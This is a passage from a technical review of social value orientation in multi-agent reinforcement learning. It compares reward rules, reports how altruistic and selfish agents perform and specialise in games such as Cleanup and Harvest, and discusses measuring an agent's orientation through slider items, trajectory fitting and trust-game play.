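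An angle of 75° might help without mixing. A 90° agent meets its target only when it earns nothing, while a 75° agent meets its target when its co-players earn 3.7 times as much as it does. An equal division is 45° from the 90° agent's target but only 30° from the 75° agent's.

Guo and colleagues later provided indirect evidence on this by applying the target-angle rule to uniform populations at five angles in nine games. Here are the collective returns in five of those games.

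| Game (players) | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (2) | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Mushrooms (5) | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |
| Gift Refinement (5) | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |
| Harvest, open map (7) | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up (7) | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |

In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, populations earned almost no reward at low angles and a lot at high ones, which confirms the main pattern of the 2020 results. But the population at 67.5° earned less than the altruists at 90°, so returns did not peak below 90°. This suggests that mixing, rather than the lower mean angle, caused the 2020 result. The evidence is weak, because Guo and colleagues did not train at 75°, used a different version of the game, and list only one random seed in their published settings for SVO training.

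The games also differ in how much concern for others they require. In Coins, agents needed an angle of only 45° to earn nearly the highest return. In Gift Refinement, where a token triples in number when one agent gives it to another, agents below 90° gained almost nothing from their orientation. A higher angle can also produce more restraint than is useful. On the open Harvest map, altruists left about 38 apples standing and collected only 255, while agents that learned from the group's total left 24 and collected 420. Guo and colleagues suggest that the altruists were leaving apples for one another.

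Their figures also support the suspicion that the target-angle rule makes 0° agents slightly competitive. In Mushrooms, 0° agents earned 6 in total, while agents that learned only from their own rewards earned 232. In Coins, the figures were 12 and 39. Comparing 0° agents with altruists under this rule therefore partly means comparing altruists with agents that do better when others do worse.

### Opposite roles under one orientation

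The uniform altruists in the 2020 study had the lowest equality score of all in HarvestPatch, 0.29, and scored only 0.41 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, with most agents doing prosocial work and giving up the apples while a smaller number ate them. Someone who saw only how many apples each agent ate would call some of them altruistic and others selfish, even though they all had an assigned orientation of 90°, learned from the same formula and met co-players from the same population.

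The formula allows both roles. A 90° agent incurs no penalty if it eats nothing while its co-players eat, but it also gets the full value of any apple it does eat. With the weight used in Cleanup, and angles in radians, the largest possible penalty is 0.16 per step, so an agent that eats an apple every six steps gets a positive training reward even if its co-players earn nothing. If all five agents hold back, none reaches its target, because none has co-players that earn anything.

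McKee and colleagues see a parallel with Kelley and Thibaut's work on matrix games. In a number of these games, when one player tries to maximise the other's outcome, the other player does better by pursuing their own payoff than by reciprocating.

The specialists kept their roles whoever else was in the group, which McKee and colleagues regard as a failure to learn a general policy. Suppose nine of the 30 agents were eaters who shared all the reward equally, which would give about the equality score seen in HarvestPatch. Then about one in seven random groups of five would contain no eater, and their apples would go to waste. Fixed roles also complicate comparisons of networks. A researcher who compares 90° agents with 0° agents may be comparing a mixture of servers and eaters with a group of eaters, so they need to record each agent's role as well as its angle.

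Agents can specialise without an extreme angle or the target-angle rule. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (dated 2022, put online in 2026) reports on pairs of agents in Cleanup. In one condition, both agents learned from the average of their two rewards, which amounts to a weighted-sum orientation of 45°. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode. Ten pairs played the normal game and ten played a harder version in which the beam failed half the time. All 20 pairs ended up with one cleaner and one free rider. So did all 20 pairs of selfish agents, so the split does not depend on concern for others in this small version of the game.

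By contrast, when agents had a combined preference for altruism and equality, both cleaned in nine of the ten pairs in the harder version and in six of ten in the normal one. In the harder version, these pairs cleaned about as much in total as the pairs that shared their rewards (0.30 against 0.28 on the paper's measure of labour), but they earned 0.31 per step instead of 0.18 and had an equality score of 0.77 instead of 0.06.

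The researchers also varied the two preferences separately. Putting more weight on the other agent's reward led to more cleaning, but at the most extreme weight the agents shared both the work and the reward much less equally. A stronger preference for equality spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the total amount. A preference for equality can therefore break up fixed roles, as mixing orientations does. It was less useful in Harvest, where rewards were already close to equal. There, in groups of five, only an extreme preference for equality made a significant difference.

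Agents in several studies from 2026 also split into roles. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, agents with the same benevolent preference and access to one another's true rewards divided into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest earned almost nothing. In some of these studies, the agents had no assigned orientation. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven small language-model agents that learned Cleanup without role labels. Three ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved.

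Even copies of one model can take different roles. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five copies play a variant of Cleanup and write down lessons for themselves after each trial. After one trial, one copy wrote that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, and another in the same group wrote that it had cleared 49 squares of the river and eaten nothing. These agents had no SVO angle, and the game rewards some division of labour, so an uneven division among 90° agents is not by itself evidence of anything specific to altruism.

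### Different orientations in four games

Both games from 2020 have incentives like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2023, Madhushani and colleagues examined whether different orientations also lead to different behaviour under other incentives. They used the weighted-sum rule, so their angles are not directly comparable with the 2020 angles.

The four environments came from Melting Pot 2.0, a public collection of multi-agent games that includes ready-made co-players for testing. Three were two-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Each player starts with one green resource, which stands for cooperation, and one red resource, which stands for defection. Players can collect more of either until one fires a beam at the other, which starts an encounter. A player with three green resources and one red is treated as cooperating with a probability of 75 percent, and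 both players receive the payoffs implied by their probabilities.

For each game, Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and a comparison group of four selfish agents. The agents played copies of themselves in about half their episodes and one another in the rest. To measure diversity, the researchers recorded what each agent was carrying in 500 encounters and took the average. The mix of resources an agent carries directly determines the payoffs, whereas a general measure, such as how often agents visit different squares, could register differences that have no effect on anyone's reward.

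In each game, the selfish agents all had similar mixtures. The mixtures varied more among agents with different orientations, with a larger share of green at higher angles. This held in all three games, so the effect of orientation extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, orientation presumably worked by changing how much risk an agent would take with an unpredictable partner.

The fourth environment, Externality Mushrooms, has five players and adds a 90° agent. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 0.4 to every player, and a blue one gives 0.75 to every player except the eater. An orange one reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and may destroy red mushrooms. An agent must stand still for 10 steps after eating a green mushroom and 15 after a blue or orange one, but red ones cause no delay.

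If we ignore delays and mushroom regrowth, a weighted-sum agent should prefer blue mushrooms to red ones at angles above 53.1°. The agents behaved roughly as this predicts. Those at 0° and −15° ate mostly red mushrooms and sometimes orange ones, while those at 60° and above ate more green and blue. Eating an orange mushroom lowers the eater's own reward, so an agent can gain from it only through its effect on others, as one would expect of a competitive agent. The selfish comparison agents all ate the different types in similar proportions.

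### A selfish agent among mixed partners

Madhushani and colleagues then stopped training these agents and used them as partners for a new agent, which learned only from its own reward. They wanted to see whether it would adjust to each partner or settle on one policy for all of them. They also trained another new agent with the selfish comparison group.

In Stag Hunt, the selfish comparison agents had all learned to defect, so the agent that trained with them learned to defect as well. The agent that trained with partners of different orientations met both cooperators and defectors, and learned to cooperate with partners that mostly cooperated and defect against those that mostly defected. In Chicken, it learned the opposite rule, because the best response in that game is to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. The agent trained with selfish partners also mixed cooperation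 and defection in Chicken, but its choice did not depend on the partner.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent always defected. Its training partners had learned either to always cooperate or to always defect. Defecting earns a higher payoff against both, so the agent had no reason in training to distinguish between them. Always defecting then hurt it against test partners that respond to its behaviour, such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 per encounter, while steady defection soon earns only 1.

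What an agent learns about others can therefore depend on which agents it trains with. The agents in Stag Hunt and Chicken gave no weight to anyone else's reward, yet they learned to tell partners apart because the difference affected their own reward. They only needed to estimate how a partner was likely to act, not what reward it was receiving.

Telling co-players apart did not reliably lead to better results with unfamiliar ones. The following scores are averages over all tests with unfamiliar co-players in each game. In each test, the worst of the compared agents gets 0 and the best gets 1.

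| Game | Trained with mixed orientations | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with mixed orientations produced the outright highest score only in Stag Hunt, where the lead was just 0.02. That lead may mean little, because scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma differed by about 0.04 even though all the newly trained agents defected against every test partner. Madhushani and colleagues had expected this shared behaviour to produce similar scores, and left the reason for the difference to future work. In Chicken, most test partners leaned towards defection, which favoured the agent that had trained with selfish partners.

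In the mushroom game, practising with partners of different ability helped more than practising with partners of different orientation. When the researchers added earlier, less skilled versions of the partners, the score rose to 0.764 with mixed orientations and to 0.846 with selfish partners.

### Orientations that change from one episode to the next

In the 2020 and 2023 studies, each agent kept one orientation throughout training. In *Role Play*, Long, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a single network to act out eight orientations, spaced 45° apart around the whole ring. The network receives its assigned angle and a prediction of its partner's angle as inputs. Its training reward mixes the agent's own reward with the weighted sum for the assigned angle, so at 45° and 90° the effective orientation is more selfish than the assigned one.

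In two-player versions of Harvest and CleanUp, the network played with partners trained by other methods. With a prosocial partner in CleanUp, the pair earned 24.4 when the network played the 0° role, 38.1 at 45° and 39.5 at 90°. With a selfish partner in Harvest, the pair earned 6.9 at 0° and about 20.5 at both 45° and 90°. The 0° agent in that Harvest pairing tended to use the penalty beam on its partner, which lowered the total.

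The network's behaviour also depended on the partner. In CleanUp it cleaned continuously when the partner was selfish. When the partner was prosocial, it cleaned while the partner harvested, and went to harvest once the partner left the orchard. The uniform altruists of 2020 had not learned to do this. Long and colleagues' agents had practised with many orientations and were given a prediction of their partner's orientation, and either could explain the difference. The competitive role, at −45°, often provoked retaliation and so received large negative rewards. In Harvest the altruistic role did badly for itself, while the prosocial role did well.

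Researchers can assign an orientation to a language model without any training. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave each player in the resource game Port of Mars a description of SVO and an angle to represent. When proposing trades, players with low angles asked for more than they offered far more often than players with high angles did. This shows that the models can act on a description of a preference, which is different from learning one through reward.

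An angle also does not specify whose rewards count. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents in a social network and added to each agent's reward the rewards of selected neighbours, such as those who formed a closed triangle with it. The choice of neighbours changed how often agents fined one another in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup. Two agents that give the same weight to others' rewards may therefore act differently because those rewards belong to different co-players.

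Mood can also move an agent away from its assigned orientation. *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, 2025) summarises a 2023 study by Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri in which simulated agents played Colored Trails, a repeated negotiation game. Each agent had a baseline policy that followed from its SVO and a mood that rose or fell with its recent results. After poor results, an agent became more likely to act spitefully and maximise its advantage over its opponent, and after good results, more likely to follow a passive strategy that avoids inequality.

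Populations with this mechanism had significantly less inequality in welfare than populations whose agents always followed their SVO, across several distributions of orientation. Collins's summary gives no effect sizes and describes no training, so the result is about how the policies combine, not what agents learn. Part of the reduction may follow from the design, because the agents that have done best are the most likely to switch to a strategy that avoids inequality.

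## Estimating an agent's orientation from its behaviour

Altruistic agents with the same assigned orientation can still behave differently, with some becoming eaters and others cleaners. A researcher comparing the networks of prosocial and selfish agents therefore also needs each agent's behavioural orientation, which is the SVO angle estimated from its choices or from how its actions divide reward. The estimate can be based on what the agent earns, counts of its helpful acts, its choices between fixed payoffs, or a model fitted to all its behaviour. With any of these methods, an observer can mistake something else, such as clumsiness or fear of punishment, for concern about others.

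### The reward angle an agent ends up with

The simplest estimate of an agent's orientation is its average reward angle over many episodes. To find out how closely this follows the assigned angle, McKee and colleagues picked one high-performing mixed population per game, with assigned angles averaging 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes. Regressing observed angle on assigned angle gave a slope of 1.51 in HarvestPatch and 2.08 in Cleanup (p < 0.001 in both). An agent assigned an angle 10° higher than another's tended to have a reward angle about 15° higher in HarvestPatch and 21° higher in Cleanup.

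Both regression lines lay below the line on which observed and assigned angles are equal, and McKee and colleagues conclude that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their orientations would suggest. Because the slopes were above 1, the gap must have been widest at the lowest assigned angles. If a 90° agent's predicted reward angle is at most 90°, a 60° agent's is at most about 45° in HarvestPatch and 28° in Cleanup.

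Part of this gap is arithmetic, because an agent has a reward angle above 45° only if it earns less than its co-players' average, and five agents cannot all do that. Four can reach 75° if the fifth earns about 12 times as much as each of them, which leaves the fifth at 5°. If all five earn the same, they all have a reward angle of 45°, whatever their assigned orientations. The reward angle can therefore be used to rank the members of a group, but each member's angle depends on who else is in the group.

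The reward angle also depends on skill. An agent that gathers nothing while its co-players gather ten apples each has a reward angle of 90°. It may be an altruist that left the apples for others, or a selfish agent that never learned to find them. A selfish agent that picks apples half as fast as everyone else has a reward angle of 63.4°. One check is to let the agent play alone. If it gathers plenty of apples alone but few with co-players, lack of skill is not the explanation.

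### Counting helpful acts

McKee and colleagues also measured how the agents in these two populations behaved. In HarvestPatch, they gave each agent an abstention score for leaving endangered apples (the last one in each patch). An agent scores 1 if it eats none of them, and eating one early in the episode lowers the score more than eating one late. They also measured the distance each agent kept from the others, because agents that spread out over separate patches are less likely to strip a patch bare.

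The measures in Cleanup were the amount of pollution each agent removed and the number of apples in view when it left for the river, which shows whether it went before the orchard was empty. The last column of the table gives the difference between agents one standard deviation below and above the mean orientation, assuming the coefficients are per degree.

| Measure | Game | Coefficient | p | Difference for 15° |
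|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention score | HarvestPatch | 0.0065 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Distance from other agents | HarvestPatch | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| Pollution cleaned per episode | Cleanup | 1.68 | 0.001 | 25 |
| Apples in view on leaving for the river | Cleanup | 0.028 | < 0.001 | 0.42 |

All four measures rise with the assigned angle. The effect on distance looks very small, at less than a tenth of a square on a 24 by 26 map if the unit is one square. The coefficient for apples in view stayed the same when McKee and colleagues controlled for how often an agent went to the river, so it does not simply reflect more frequent trips.

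Nearly all the agents had assigned angles between 60° and 90°, so these regressions don't show how well the measures would separate 0° from 45°. To convert a count of cleaned squares into an angle, a researcher would need agents of known orientation playing the same game with similar co-players.

A selfish agent that has learned to avoid fines can do well on both HarvestPatch measures. A fine cancels the reward from 50 apples, so eating an endangered apple lowers the agent's expected reward once the chance of being fined for it exceeds 2 percent. Such an agent would leave the apple and might also keep its distance from other agents to stay out of the beam's range. To distinguish it from a prosocial agent, the experimenter would have to switch off the beam, let the agent continue learning, and see whether its restraint lasts. The further learning is necessary because a network that has stopped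 learning would go on abstaining even though the beam no longer works.

Cleaning has a similar problem. In the two-player version of Cleanup described earlier, every pair of selfish agents included one that cleaned, presumably because it would otherwise have had nothing to eat.

### Choices between fixed divisions

Psychologists remove fear and expectations from the measurement by letting one person decide both payoffs while the other has no move. The SVO Slider Measure, introduced by Murphy and colleagues in 2011, has six main items of this kind. In each, the person marks the division she likes best on a line between two of the four ideal points on the SVO ring. In one item, she keeps any amount from 50 to 100 and the other person gets 150 minus that amount.

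If S is the average amount she keeps over the six items and O is the average she gives, her score is

SVO = arctan((O − 50) / (S − 50))

Subtracting 50 puts the origin at the centre of the ring. The next table shows the choices of an example agent with a weighted-sum orientation of 30°.

| Item | One end (self, other) | Other end (self, other) | Choice at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
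| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |

The agent keeps 84.2 on average and gives 75.8, so its score is arctan(25.8 / 34.2), or 37.1°. Murphy and colleagues classify scores above 57.15° as altruistic, from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic and below −12.04° as competitive. These boundaries look odd because the six lines cover only part of the ring. A perfect altruist scores 61.4° instead of 90°, and a consistent competitor scores −16.3° instead of −45°.

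Agents with other orientations also score 37.1°, like the 30° agent. A weighted sum is always highest at one end of a line, so a weighted-sum agent never needs to choose a point in the middle. Its score changes only when it switches ends on some item. Apart from ties, orientations between −45° and 90° can produce only seven scores.

| Weighted-sum orientation | Slider score | Category |
|---|---|---|
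| −45° to −23.2° | −16.3° | competitive |
| −23.2° to 0° | −7.8° | individualistic |
| 0° to 22.4° | 7.8° | individualistic |
| 22.4° to 23.2° | 28.6° | prosocial |
| 23.2° to 45° | 37.1° | prosocial |
| 45° to 66.8° | 52.9° | prosocial |
| 66.8° to 90° | 61.4° | altruistic |

The most common score among Murphy and colleagues' participants was 7.82°, which is consistent with either slight concern for others or none. A researcher would have to add lines with other slopes to tell a 5° agent from a 20° agent. The six items also barely distinguish the two prosocial motives, since someone who always picks the most equal division scores 37.5°. The measure has nine further items to separate those motives.

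In people, the Slider Measure is fairly stable. When 46 participants took it twice, a week apart, their scores correlated at 0.915, compared with 0.599 for an older questionnaire based on the ring. *Test retest reliability of the SVO slider measure* cites lower correlations from other studies, between about 0.66 and 0.79, and only a weak relation to self-reported prosocial behaviour. Even for people, the result depends partly on the questionnaire. According to *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, the Slider agrees only moderately with the Triple Dominance Measure, in which people choose between a prosocial, an individualistic and a competitive option.

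### The Slider Measure in a gridworld

An agent trained in Cleanup cannot read payoffs on a page, so it would have to make each choice by acting. Suppose the agent stands in a room with two gates. Behind each gate is one pile of apples for the agent and another for a co-player, and going through one gate closes the other. The payoffs must be whole apples. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) give a scoring formula with a scale factor, which multiplies the 50 subtracted from each player's mean payoff. At a scale of 0.2, the scorer subtracts 10 instead, and the four ideal points, with the agent's apples first, become 20 and 10, 17 and 17, 10 and 20, and 17 and 3.

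Both gates should be equally far from the agent, and all the piles should be within its view. The co-player should have no beam and no later chance to respond. The agent also has to learn what the gates do, which is harder to arrange. If the agent practises all six choices with its assigned reward, the test shows only that the training worked. If it practises for its own apples alone, the practice may change the preference that the test is meant to measure. A better design would train it with its assigned reward on some combinations of piles and test it on others.

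The score of an agent trained under the target-angle rule depends on the size of the piles. With the weight used in HarvestPatch, and angles in radians, the largest possible penalty in one step is 0.31, less than the value of one apple. If only that step counted, even a 90° agent would take the larger pile for itself whenever the two differed, and its score of 7.8° would class it as an individualist. With smoothed rewards, the penalty continues after the choice, so the score could also depend on how long the episode lasts.

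Random behaviour is another concern. Choosing the middle of every line gives a score of 22.6°, just over the boundary between individualistic and prosocial. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* found that the measure classifies random responses unevenly. The consistency of an agent's choices provides a partial check. The six lines connect every pair of the four ideal points, so an agent's choices between the ends should fit some ranking of those points. Of the 64 possible patterns of choices, 24 fit one. An agent that picked gates at random would therefore pass 37.5 percent of the time, so a researcher would need to repeat the test.

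Choosing between gates takes little skill, so an agent that is bad at gathering apples could still show what it prefers. It is harder to rule out that the agent holds back from fear of punishment. A selfish agent should take the larger pile if it has learned that this co-player cannot punish it, but an agent that learned to leave apples alone when others were present may keep doing so in the new room.

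### Fitting an angle to a trajectory

An observer who cannot give an agent specially designed choices can instead look for the orientation that best explains its ordinary behaviour. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) did this with human drivers in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. They assumed that each driver follows the weighted-sum formula, with rewards for things like delay, comfort and the distance between cars. They learned the reward functions from recorded traffic using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

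For each candidate angle, their program computes the paths the cars would take if every driver responded optimally to the others. The closer the predicted path is to the observed one, the more likely the angle. A second version calculates how close the observed path is to the best path for a driver with that angle. The program repeats the estimate as the cars move.

Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges on a highway in the United States. Their baseline planned each car's path as if the other cars would stay in their lanes. Treating the drivers as selfish players who respond to one another reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5 percent. Using the best fixed angle for each driver in each merge reduced it by 18 percent, and using an angle that could change during the merge reduced it by 25 percent.

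The advantage of letting the angle change makes it harder to read the estimate as a lasting preference. In one merge, the driver in the target lane at first looked selfish and left no gap. A few seconds later the driver dropped back and looked more prosocial, then closed the gap after the merge and looked selfish again. The driver's concern for the merging driver may have changed, but the angle is the model's main adjustable quantity, so errors in the assumed rewards can also shift the estimate. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). If their reward functions penalised running out of lane too lightly, drivers in a hurry to merge would look more competitive than they were.

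The method also works only when the agents affect each other. In a simulation with a car whose true orientation was 80°, the estimate was uncertain before the cars interacted, quickly converged on the true angle during the merge, and drifted away afterwards. Similarly, when two agents eat in distant patches of HarvestPatch, their behaviour reveals little about how much they care for each other. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) credits the approach with reproducing human driving better, but argues that the field still lacks a measure of social preference that works across driving situations.

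Orientation would be easier to estimate in gridworld agents in one respect, because the researcher knows exactly how much reward each event gives. The researcher could train reference agents at many angles and find which one would most probably have taken the observed actions. This would require several reference agents at each angle, because agents with the same orientation can take opposite roles, and it would also require the right list of rewards. For example, a selfish agent might spare an endangered apple to avoid a fine, and the patch might later yield two more apples for each of the agent's four co-players. An observer who left fines out of the model would infer a weighted-sum orientation of at least 26.6°, the angle at which two apples for the average co-player make up for the loss of one of the agent's own.

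### Agents that help only reciprocators

A deeper problem is that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Madhushani and colleagues used, no weighted-sum orientation from 0° to 90° makes an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Any orientation in that range altruistic enough to make an agent cooperate with a cooperator also makes it cooperate with a defector.

A fitting procedure will still return an angle. Suppose the agent meets cooperators and defectors equally often, and the observer uses a choice model like that of Schwarting and colleagues, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its weighted sum. The best fit between −45° and 90° is then about 20°. At that angle the model predicts cooperation with 30 percent of cooperators and 60 percent of defectors, while the agent cooperates with all the cooperators and none of the defectors.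 The estimate also depends on the agent's partners. It would rise to 90° if the agent met only cooperators and fall to −45° if it met only defectors.

Whether such an agent has an orientation depends on the formula. Its behaviour fits a stable preference for equal rewards, as in a 45° agent under the target-angle rule with a large penalty, but also fits a selfish agent that expects to meet the same partner again and benefit from its continued cooperation. *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) treats reciprocity as a separate measure of how much a person's social preferences change with information about the other person's intentions or past behaviour. For a learning agent, this would mean repeating the gate test with co-players that had helped it and others that had harmed it, and reporting an angle for each group.

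### People and SVO models in the trust game

Estimating an agent's orientation from its behaviour assumes that the model predicts behaviour correctly when the orientation is known. *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making* (Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith, 2022) compared people with learning agents in the trust game. In each of the game's five turns, an investor receives ten coins and sends any number of them to a trustee, who receives three times that number and decides how many to return.

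Each agent's training reward was its own coins, plus a weight times the other player's coins, minus a second weight times the absolute difference between the two players' coins. Both weights were 0 for selfish agents and random values up to 0.5 for prosocial ones. This reward does not correspond to a single angle either. With both weights at 0.25, an agent values the other player's coins relative to its own as a weighted-sum agent at 33.7° would when it is ahead, and as a selfish agent would when it is behind.

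Duggins and colleagues had 198 people play 30 games each against software that became more generous when the player was generous. Afterwards, 115 said they had tried to get a high score for both players, and 83 said they had tried to earn as much as possible for themselves. The prosocial group transferred 15 percentage points more of their available coins than the selfish group. Prosocial agents were also more generous than selfish ones, by 8 points for neural networks and by 3 points for agents that chose by recalling similar past situations.

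The trustee's last move is especially informative because the investor can no longer respond, so a trustee who was generous only to attract further investment should keep everything. This makes the move close to a Slider item inside an ordinary game. Prosocial people were 16 percentage points less likely than the others to keep nearly everything on this move. For the agents, the difference was 34 points with neural networks and 22 with recall.

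The agents therefore reproduced the direction of the effect but not its details. Prosocial agents' strategies matched those of prosocial people no better than selfish agents' strategies did. Against greedy trustees, the prosocial agents kept investing small amounts, while prosocial people sometimes invested everything and then quickly went back to investing nothing. Adjusting the weights to fit individual participants, which Duggins and colleagues did not do, might have improved the match. But a fixed concern for others does not by itself produce a sudden withdrawal after a disappointment, so an observer who fitted only these two weights could misjudge a person who reciprocates.

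### How warm an agent seems to its partners

People also form impressions of an agent's motives without a formal model. McKee, Bai and Fiske had 501 people play Coins with agents trained at 0° or 45°. Each agent had a steady version and a clumsy version, which replaced about half of its choices with random actions. After each one-minute episode, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was.

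In all three studies, participants rated the 45° agents as significantly warmer than the 0° agents. In the third study, 301 people each rated one agent after playing a single one-minute episode with it. They then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Each additional point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would stay with the agent. Their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than their score in the game did.

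These ratings separate two orientations in a game where the difference is easy to see, because a selfish agent keeps taking coins in the participant's colour. They don't provide a scale for telling 45° from 60°. Clumsiness also affected how people felt about an agent. In the first two studies, participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one, perhaps because it took fewer of their coins. One participant described a 45° agent as erratic, not very smart and easy to steal from, so people may mistake an agent's restraint for incompetence even when they benefit from it.

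## Whether a prosocial agent needs to represent others' outcomes

An agent's choices leave open whether its network contains any estimate of how its co-players are doing. One argument holds that a prosocial agent's network must contain such an estimate. It starts from the training reward and needs no experiment:

1. A prosocial agent's training reward depends on its co-players' rewards.
2. The critic learns to predict the agent's future training reward.
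3. If the critic predicts accurately, its output therefore varies with the rewards that co-players can expect.
4. A selfish agent's training reward does not depend on its co-players' rewards, so nothing pushes its critic to vary with them.
5. Prosocial and selfish agents therefore differ in whether their networks represent co-player outcomes.

Under the weighted-sum rule, the argument is sound for the critic's output. The claim about selfish agents and the inference from an output to a representation are both problematic.

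### What the critic has to predict

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the best possible prediction under the weighted-sum rule splits in two:

V = cos θ · V_own + sin θ · V_others

V_own is the reward the agent can expect in the rest of the episode, and V_others is the average its co-players can expect. Suppose the agent can expect 10 apples in each of two scenes, while its co-players can expect 10 each in the first and none in the second. A 0° critic should output 10 for both scenes. A 45° critic should output 14.1 for the first and 7.1 for the second, so if it gave both the same value, it would be wrong about at least one.

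This holds only as far as the agent's observations allow. McKee and colleagues' agents see only part of the map, so when a co-player is out of view, the best prediction of its reward is an average over what it might be doing. It also requires outcomes to vary. The uniform 45° populations in Cleanup earned almost nothing, so a critic that always predicted zero reward for everyone would have been nearly right.

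The claim about selfish agents fails under the target-angle rule, which penalises even a 0° agent when its co-players earn any reward. In HarvestPatch, a 0° agent whose co-players earn as much as it does loses about 157 per episode if the angle is in radians. It collects only about 20 apples per episode if the published returns are sums over 30 agents. On these assumptions, most of what a "selfish" agent's critic had to predict was a penalty that depended on the co-players.

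### One number for two quantities

The critic outputs a single number, so an output of 2.83 from a 45° critic could reflect expected returns of 4 for the agent and 0 for its co-player, the reverse, or 2 for each. The layers before the output could estimate the two returns separately and then combine them, or estimate the mixture directly from features such as the number of apples in view. Training corrects only errors in the mixture, so it does not favour either method.

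In some situations the mixture needs no information about co-players. In Cleanup, for example, a clean river brings apples to everyone in the field. If the average co-player can always expect k times as much reward as the agent, the formula becomes V = (cos θ + k sin θ) · V_own, which is a selfish critic's prediction multiplied by a constant. With k = 1 and a 45° orientation, the constant is 1.41. The argument for a difference therefore applies only when the ratio between the agent's expected reward and its co-players' changes, as when one agent leaves for the river and the others stay to eat.

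Network design affects where the mixture could appear. McKee and colleagues' critic is a linear readout from the network's recurrent layer, so if the critic is accurate, a weighted sum of that layer's units equals the mixture. A probe trained to find co-player outcomes in that layer could partly succeed by using the mixture, which is correlated with them. Madhushani and colleagues' agents have an additional 256-unit layer between the recurrent layer and the prediction, and the mixture may first appear in that additional layer.

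The rule also determines which outcomes matter. Under the weighted-sum rule, rewards that co-players have already received add the same amount to every option, so neither the critic nor the policy has a reason to compute a running total that researchers could look for. Under the target-angle rule with smoothed rewards, the total matters. For example, if a 45° agent in HarvestPatch has a running sum of 1 and its co-players average 3, eating an apple lowers its penalty by about 0.05 per step, but if the agent has 3 and the others average 1, eating an apple raises the penalty by about 0.015 per step.

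### The policy can work with less

Only the policy selects actions, and the critic's predictions just help train it. Deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behavior. So the policy might not track co-players' future outcomes, even if the critic must.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what the actor and the critic each need to represent. They define an optimal representation as the smallest set of internal states that allows the best possible performance. In their example, an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The actor needs only two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic needs a separate state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are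 still to come. The critic's states do not distinguish defective parts from good ones, so an agent with only those states would do best to reject every part.

Two internal states would also be enough for a Cleanup agent whose best policy is to clean when the river is dirty and eat when it is not. The agent would not need information about who will eat the apples that grow because of its cleaning.

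Garcin and colleagues then trained agents in Procgen, a set of 16 single-player games, and compared networks whose policy and critic shared one representation with networks where each had its own. With a standard algorithm, separation reduced the information identifying the current level in the policy's representation by 20 percent and increased the information about which action the agent had just taken by 23 percent. The critic's representation changed in the opposite direction, with level information rising by 35 percent and action information falling by 48 percent.

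However, information about the value of the current state rose in both, by 37 percent for the policy and 41 percent for the critic. Garcin and colleagues attribute the policy's increase to the training data, because the separate critic led the agent to visit situations containing more information about value, and the policy's representation extracted about the same share of it as before. A trained policy may therefore contain more information than it needs.

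In the SVO agents, the policy and the critic read from the same recurrent layer, so the policy can use any information the layer encodes for the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the critic's errors dominate training, a shared representation may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. Finding co-players' outcomes encoded in the shared layer would therefore not show that the agent acts on them.

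### What a policy needs to distinguish about its co-players

*Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) identifies the least an agent has to know about its co-players to act optimally. It treats two co-player policies as equivalent if the same responses are best against both, so an optimal agent needs to know only which equivalence class its co-player belongs to. A stricter "valued" equivalence also requires the best responses to earn the same payoff against both co-players. A policy has to distinguish co-players only by the first equivalence, but a critic estimates payoffs, so the distinctions it has to make are close to those of the second.

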